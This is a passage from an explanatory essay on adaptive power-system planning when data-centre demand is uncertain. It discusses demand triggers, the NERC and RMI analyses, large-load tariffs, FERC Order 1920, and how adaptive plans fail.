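The compromise plans in step 1 matter because the cheapest plans for single scenarios rarely contain options, such as the secured sites in the earlier fuel-shock example. Step 2 uses the words "nearly all" because one extreme scenario can reduce the smallest amount to zero.

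An option is worth buying if it costs less than it saves on average, which the planner can calculate as in that example. It also has to last long enough to be used, so a three-year permit is no use for a plant that the region may need in ten years.

### Where adaptive plans come from

Policy researchers and water planners developed this approach. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making*, Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) proposed that governments adopt a plan together with signposts (conditions to monitor) and triggers (values at which to change course). In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat (2013) added maps of possible sequences of measures, using water management in the Rhine delta as their case. Each measure has a tipping point, the conditions beyond which it no longer meets its objective. The date when conditions reach that point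 varies by scenario. The map shows which measures are still available then and which ones an earlier choice has ruled out.

Power planners have to allow for inflated demand figures. A developer may file several applications for one data centre, and a utility may earn more if it counts them all as real demand. This problem matters less in planning for a river delta, because nobody gains by overstating a water level.

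### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger has to go off while there is still time to build. Suppose the existing system can serve a peak of *K*, demand could grow by up to *g* a year, a new plant takes *L* years, and measuring demand and reaching a decision takes another *a* years. The planner should start building when peak demand reaches

$$
D^{*}=K-g\,(L+a)
$$

If the system can serve 12 gigawatts, demand grows by 0.5 gigawatts a year, the decision takes one year and the plant takes five, the trigger is 9 gigawatts of demand. If the planner already holds a site, a permit and a grid connection, the plant might take only three years, and the trigger rises to 10 gigawatts. The planner then has two more years to see whether the demand is real.

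With growth of 1 gigawatt a year, the two triggers fall to 6 and 8 gigawatts. A region whose peak demand is already 9 gigawatts has passed both, so it cannot wait for new demand to appear in metered data. It needs an earlier indicator, such as signed contracts.

This example shows part of a possible plan for a made-up region in 2026, where data-centre developers have signed contracts for 0.8 gigawatts and asked for 5 gigawatts.

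| Item | Decision in 2026 | Trigger for the next step | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, batteries and paid demand reduction | Build | None | Now | State regulator |
| Gas plant that may be needed in 2032 | Buy the site, permit and grid connection | Contracts backed by deposits pass 1.5 GW: start building | End of 2028 | State regulator |
| Large transformer | Order a spare of a standard size | First customer starts construction: assign it to that site | Delivery, in 2030 | Head of the network company |
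| Old gas plant due to close in 2029 | Pay for upkeep | Forecast reserve margin for 2030 falls below target: delay closure | Mid-2028 | Grid operator |
| Second gas plant, for 2036 | Postpone | Contracts pass 2.5 GW and half the sites are under construction: start building | End of 2030 | State regulator |

The plan should also state what happens if a deadline arrives while the evidence is still unclear. For the first gas plant, the default might be to build nothing and either let later customers wait or connect them on the condition that the operator can switch them off. Without a default, planners can let the deadline pass and postpone the decision.

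### A demand forecast that keeps moving

Growth in data centres is testing this kind of planning in the United States. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) forecasts that over ten years, peak demand across most of North America will grow by 224 gigawatts in summer and 245 in winter. The previous year's forecasts were 132 and 149. NERC's forecast of summer growth has almost tripled since 2023, when it was 80 gigawatts. New data centres account for most of the projected growth.

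Demand itself has risen far more slowly. Utility Dive reported in May that NERC expected a summer peak of about 865 gigawatts in 2026, up from about 842 in 2023. That increase averages less than 8 gigawatts a year, while the ten-year forecast implies 22.

The forecast is open to doubt because NERC compiles it from figures supplied by utilities and grid operators, who rely on what developers tell them. Developers often pursue more sites than they intend to use, and generally don't disclose the alternatives. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* describes the extreme case of Georgia Power. By May 2026, developers had proposed projects there that could need more than 68 gigawatts by 2032, about four times the utility's record peak demand. Over 60 gigawatts of this was still in early technical review, with no binding commitment.

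Large customers also connect late and use less power than they requested. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres drew about half the power they had requested. Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reports that major grid operators cut their demand forecasts for summer 2026 because data centres were connecting slowly.

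Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, argue that NERC applies a looser standard of proof to data centres than to new power stations. NERC includes data centres once their commitments justify a grid study, but when it assesses the risk of shortages it counts a new power station only after the owner has signed a connection agreement. They also cite an estimate that the supply of chips would limit US data-centre growth to 65 gigawatts by 2030, compared with about 90 in utilities' forecasts. Environmental groups commissioned the review, and the chip estimate comes from a 2024 report, which is old for this industry. The objection about standards of proof is stronger because it doesn't depend on any forecast.

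Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. A fall in share prices is unlikely to stop half-built data centres, but projects for the 2030s still need finance. These worries should therefore affect a planner's view of demand in the 2030s more than in 2027.

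Even so, RMI notes that data-centre operators keep raising their investment plans. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* estimates that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today, a range 60% higher than in its previous scenarios. A planner who dismissed the forecasts in 2023 would have been wrong about the direction. But the high end of EPRI's range is nearly twice the low end, and most transmission lines take longer to build than the time left until 2030.

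### Which evidence should count as a trigger

A developer's request is weak evidence of future demand, a signed contract with a deposit is better, and construction is better still, but the stronger evidence arrives later. If a planner waits until a data centre starts drawing power, they will know exactly how much it uses, but the power station will be years late. A sensible planner therefore acts on the strongest evidence that still leaves enough time to build.

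Some grid operators already work this way. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, now includes a project due within three years only if it has a firm commitment, such as a service or construction contract. PJM counts only part of the demand from later projects unless they show progress, such as control of a site. ERCOT delays contracted projects by 180 days in its adjusted forecast and counts half of their requested power. After these and other adjustments, its forecast for 2030 included 37% of the power customers had requested.

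ERCOT's 50% figure reflects how existing data centres behaved during their initial operations, according to NERC. A site that starts at half power may later approach full power, so the figure is a better guide to demand in the first few years than over the working life of a gas plant.

Utilities can also make requests more informative by charging for them. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to prove they can pay, cover the cost of studies and pay a fee if they break their contracts. Developers had asked for 30 gigawatts before the tariff, and then signed new contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, on top of 12.2 already under contract. RMI reports that AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third, and that similar terms cut Indiana Michigan Power's forecast by about half.

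Those falls are good evidence that many requests were speculative. National demand may have fallen less, because some developers could have gone to a utility with easier terms. A regulator that bases a trigger on signed contracts should therefore compare its list of contracts with those of neighbouring states. Pennsylvania has passed a law that gives its regulator access to the contracts for this purpose.

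### RMI's test of two ways to build

Many utilities are adding gas plants to meet forecast demand. Georgia's regulator has approved almost 10 gigawatts of new capacity, nearly 6 of it gas, and in Louisiana the utility Entergy intends to build more than 5.2 gigawatts of gas plants for Meta's data centres. In August 2026, RMI, a non-profit that promotes clean energy, published *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, in which Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg modelled what could go wrong.

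The model represents a medium-sized utility in the Midwest, with data calibrated to a real utility's plan. Under the gas-first strategy, the utility builds enough efficient gas plants to serve all the data centres that might come, and meets other growth with solar power and demand reduction. Under the portfolio strategy, it builds the cheapest mix for the whole system, as calculated by a capacity expansion model. This mix has more solar power, batteries and long-duration storage. It includes several gigawatts of gas if data-centre demand is high, but very little if demand is low.

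RMI planned for high demand with both strategies and tested each plan twice, once with all the demand and once with only part of it. In a fifth case, the benchmark, RMI correctly planned for low demand. The table combines the differences RMI reports, assuming that all customers share the cost equally per kilowatt-hour and that a household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

| What the utility planned | Data-centre demand that arrives | Extra generation cost per household, a year |
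|---|---|---|
| Portfolio for low demand | Part | Benchmark |
| Portfolio for high demand | All | $7 |
| Gas first for high demand | All | $35 |
| Portfolio for high demand | Part | $101 |
| Gas first for high demand | Part | $153 |

A wrong demand forecast costs households more than a wrong choice of technology. Overestimating demand adds $101 even with the cheaper strategy, while choosing gas first adds $28 or $52. If the utility forecasts correctly and builds the cheapest mix, households pay almost the same whether or not the data centres come. Across the whole system, the wrong forecast costs $700 million a year with the portfolio.

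RMI concludes that utilities should prefer portfolios, but part of this result was certain in advance. If demand arrives as planned, the cheapest mix a model can find can't cost more than one the modeller has forced to include gas. The result when demand falls short is more informative because the model did not plan for that case. The portfolio then saves $400 million a year, compared with $300 million when all the demand arrives, partly because solar panels and batteries still save fuel when demand is low, while an idle gas plant does not.

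The model also suggests what to build now. By 2030, the portfolio includes at least the following under either forecast:

| Resource | Smallest amount in either plan |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 4,341 MW |
| Demand reduction and shifting | 1,085 MW |
| Gas plants | 696 MW |
| Batteries | 327 MW |
| Long-duration storage | 250 MW |

This is the calculation in step 2, but with only two plans. RMI varied data-centre demand but not gas prices, construction costs or local opposition to solar farms. Each plan was also the cheapest for one forecast, so the list can't include a site or permit that would be useful only as insurance. The planner should treat these amounts as candidates to put through the stress tests.

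### Too little or too much

RMI focuses on overbuilding, which it describes as historically the more common error in US forecasts. In the early 1970s, utilities ordered large nuclear stations to meet expected growth, then cancelled some of them when growth slowed. RMI does not estimate the cost of building too little because its model can't represent the main consequences, which are customers waiting for a connection, lost revenue for the utility and slower local growth.

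Building too little is also a risk. NERC finds that 13 of its 23 areas face a risk of too little supply within ten years. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an Ascend Analytics estimate that more than 80% of the new large loads proposed for connection in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. The actual gap should be smaller, because many proposed projects are never built.

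A planner can use RMI's $700 million to work out how costly a shortage would have to be. Let *p* be the chance that all the demand arrives, and *U* the yearly cost of having planned for too little if it does. Building for high demand pays on average if

$$
p\,U>(1-p)\times \$0.7\text{ billion}
$$

A shortage has to cost more than $0.7 billion a year if the chance is 50%, and more than $2.1 billion a year if it is 25%. The cost is probably below these figures for a utility that can connect customers two years late without losing them, but it may be well above them for one that risks blackouts in a cold winter.

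Buying in stages avoids much of the choice between building now and waiting. The regulator approves a first group of plants for demand that is already firm, and ties each later group to contracts, deposits or construction progress. Colorado does this with a main round of bids, a supplementary round and a reserve of extra projects. Batteries and solar farms suit the approach because a utility can add them in small amounts.

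The cheapest option may be for data centres to agree to use less power when supply is tight. Texas lawmakers have given ERCOT the authority to cut off new large loads to prevent a grid emergency. Brooks and colleagues note that ERCOT assumes in its forecast that this will reduce the growth in peak demand by 84%. The authority has not yet been tested in a long emergency, so a planner shouldn't count on the full reduction. Backup generators at data centres also run out of fuel in a long cold spell unless somebody delivers more.

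### Who pays for a mistake

Under ordinary utility regulation, all customers pay for approved investments through their rates, including people who have never used an AI system. Regulators can instead make shareholders bear the loss on a bad investment. When Washington state abandoned its nuclear projects, bondholders lost more than $2 billion.

Newer tariffs and contracts try to keep the cost with the customer who caused it.

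| What goes wrong | Who pays under ordinary rates | Who pays with a strict large-load tariff |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre never opens or uses much less than planned | Other customers, or shareholders if the regulator refuses the cost | The developer, through minimum bills, collateral and exit fees |
| The data centre leaves when its contract ends | Other customers, until new demand takes up the capacity | Mostly the same |
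| The utility builds too little | Waiting customers lose time; everyone faces higher prices or outages if the data centre connects anyway | The data centre, if its contract lets the operator switch it off first |

The earlier example of a plant that costs 1,000 and lasts 40 years illustrates the second row, which is easy to overlook. The plant needs 58 a year to recover its cost at a 5% discount rate. A 15-year contract that pays this full yearly charge covers about 605 of the cost, and the remaining 395 depends on someone needing the plant after year 15. New demand may well fill the gap, but stricter climate laws or cheaper batteries could also have made the plant useless by then, and exit fees will long since have expired. A regulator can reduce this risk with a longer contract or higher yearly payments.

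Some utilities are trying a further separation, known as a GenCo. Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* describes a sister company that owns and finances a power station for a particular customer, such as a data centre. The sister company sells the electricity to the utility, which resells it to that customer, so ordinary customers do not finance the plant. This protection depends on the utility's contract with its sister company. If the utility must keep paying after the data centre closes, its other customers can still end up covering the cost.

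Once an unnecessary plant is built, even a perfect tariff can only change who pays for the wasted steel, turbines and labour. The tariff is useful mainly because a developer who has to pay for an unused power station has a good reason to ask for the right size.

### Rules that force planners to look further ahead

Tariffs improve the evidence, but they don't make regional planners look beyond the next few years. FERC tried to do that for transmission with Order No. 1920, which it approved by two votes to one in May 2024. ENR's *Feds Issue Final Rules to Boost Transmission Project Expansion* reported that the order requires regional planners to look at least 20 years ahead. They must draw up at least three plausible and distinct scenarios, test each against extreme weather, and repeat the process at least every five years.

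A 20-year planning horizon is barely long enough for most lines. A need that appears right after one review may wait five years for the next, and the line may take another twelve to enter service, which leaves only three years of its benefits within the horizon. The order reduces this end effect by requiring planners to count a line's benefits for at least 20 years after it enters service. It does not require them to select any line, so a region can complete every step without building anything.

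The rule has moved slowly. FERC largely upheld it in April 2025, and the regions were due to submit compliance plans from June 2025, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. Global Transmission's *US grid experts flag challenges as FERC faces lengthy Order 1920 compliance* reported that FERC was still receiving plans and requests for more time a year later. Opponents have challenged the order in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Utilities and Republican-led states argue that FERC exceeded its authority, while consumer and clean-energy groups think the order is too weak, according to Goldberg (2025), in *FERC Faces 4th Circ. Heat Over Grid Policy Revamp*. Harvard's tracker lists oral argument on 15 September 2026.

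Britain has a close counterpart in the two plans that NESO prepares.

| | FERC Order 1920 | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Period | At least 20 years | 2030 to 2050 |
| Futures considered | At least three scenarios | One government-approved pathway, with optional tests against others |
| Review | At least every five years | Every three years |
| What it covers | Regional transmission | Generation and storage by zone, then transmission to match |

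The British arrangement covers more of the system and lets NESO correct mistakes sooner, while the American rule gives better protection against planning for the wrong future. Even three years is a long time for data centres, since the US forecast nearly tripled in two years. It would make sense to update demand figures every year and leave the choice of major lines to the longer cycle. Missouri already requires utilities to update their plans annually.

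### How adaptive plans fail

A trigger is useless if nobody has to act on it. The winter-protection recommendations made after the 2011 Texas freeze were not binding, and plants froze again in 2021. Similarly, a utility could record that demand contracts have passed the trigger and then commission another study instead of acting.

Interested parties may also dispute the measured value of a trigger. A regulated utility usually earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to report strong demand. A developer who wants a quick connection has a similar reason. The people who measure the trigger should have no stake in the result, and they should publish past forecasts alongside actual outcomes, as ERCOT has begun to do.

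Reviews can also do harm. If a twelve-year transmission project in Britain faces about four reviews, each with a 10% chance of cancelling it, the line has a 34% chance of never being finished. Investors and manufacturers will charge more or stay away because of that risk. Order 1920 addresses this by limiting the main reasons for reconsidering a chosen line to serious delay, a large cost increase and a change in the law. A planner can apply the same principle to any project under construction by allowing a review to stop it if the remaining cost exceeds the remaining benefit, but not simply because someone now prefers another plan.

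Delay that looks like prudence is the hardest failure to spot. A government can say it is "keeping our options open" whether it has bought sites and permits or done nothing. Britain still wanted to keep carbon capture as an option in 2018, after a decade of abandoned projects. Waiting for a better technology can be very expensive, as the British model runs showed, and more frequent reviews don't necessarily help. In the Greek study, a strongly short-sighted planner still built wind farms too late despite yearly reviews.

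Readers can test such a claim by asking what the government has paid to keep the option, how much sooner it could build as a result, and when the option expires. If nobody has paid anything and there is no expiry date, the government has postponed the decision without making a later one easier.
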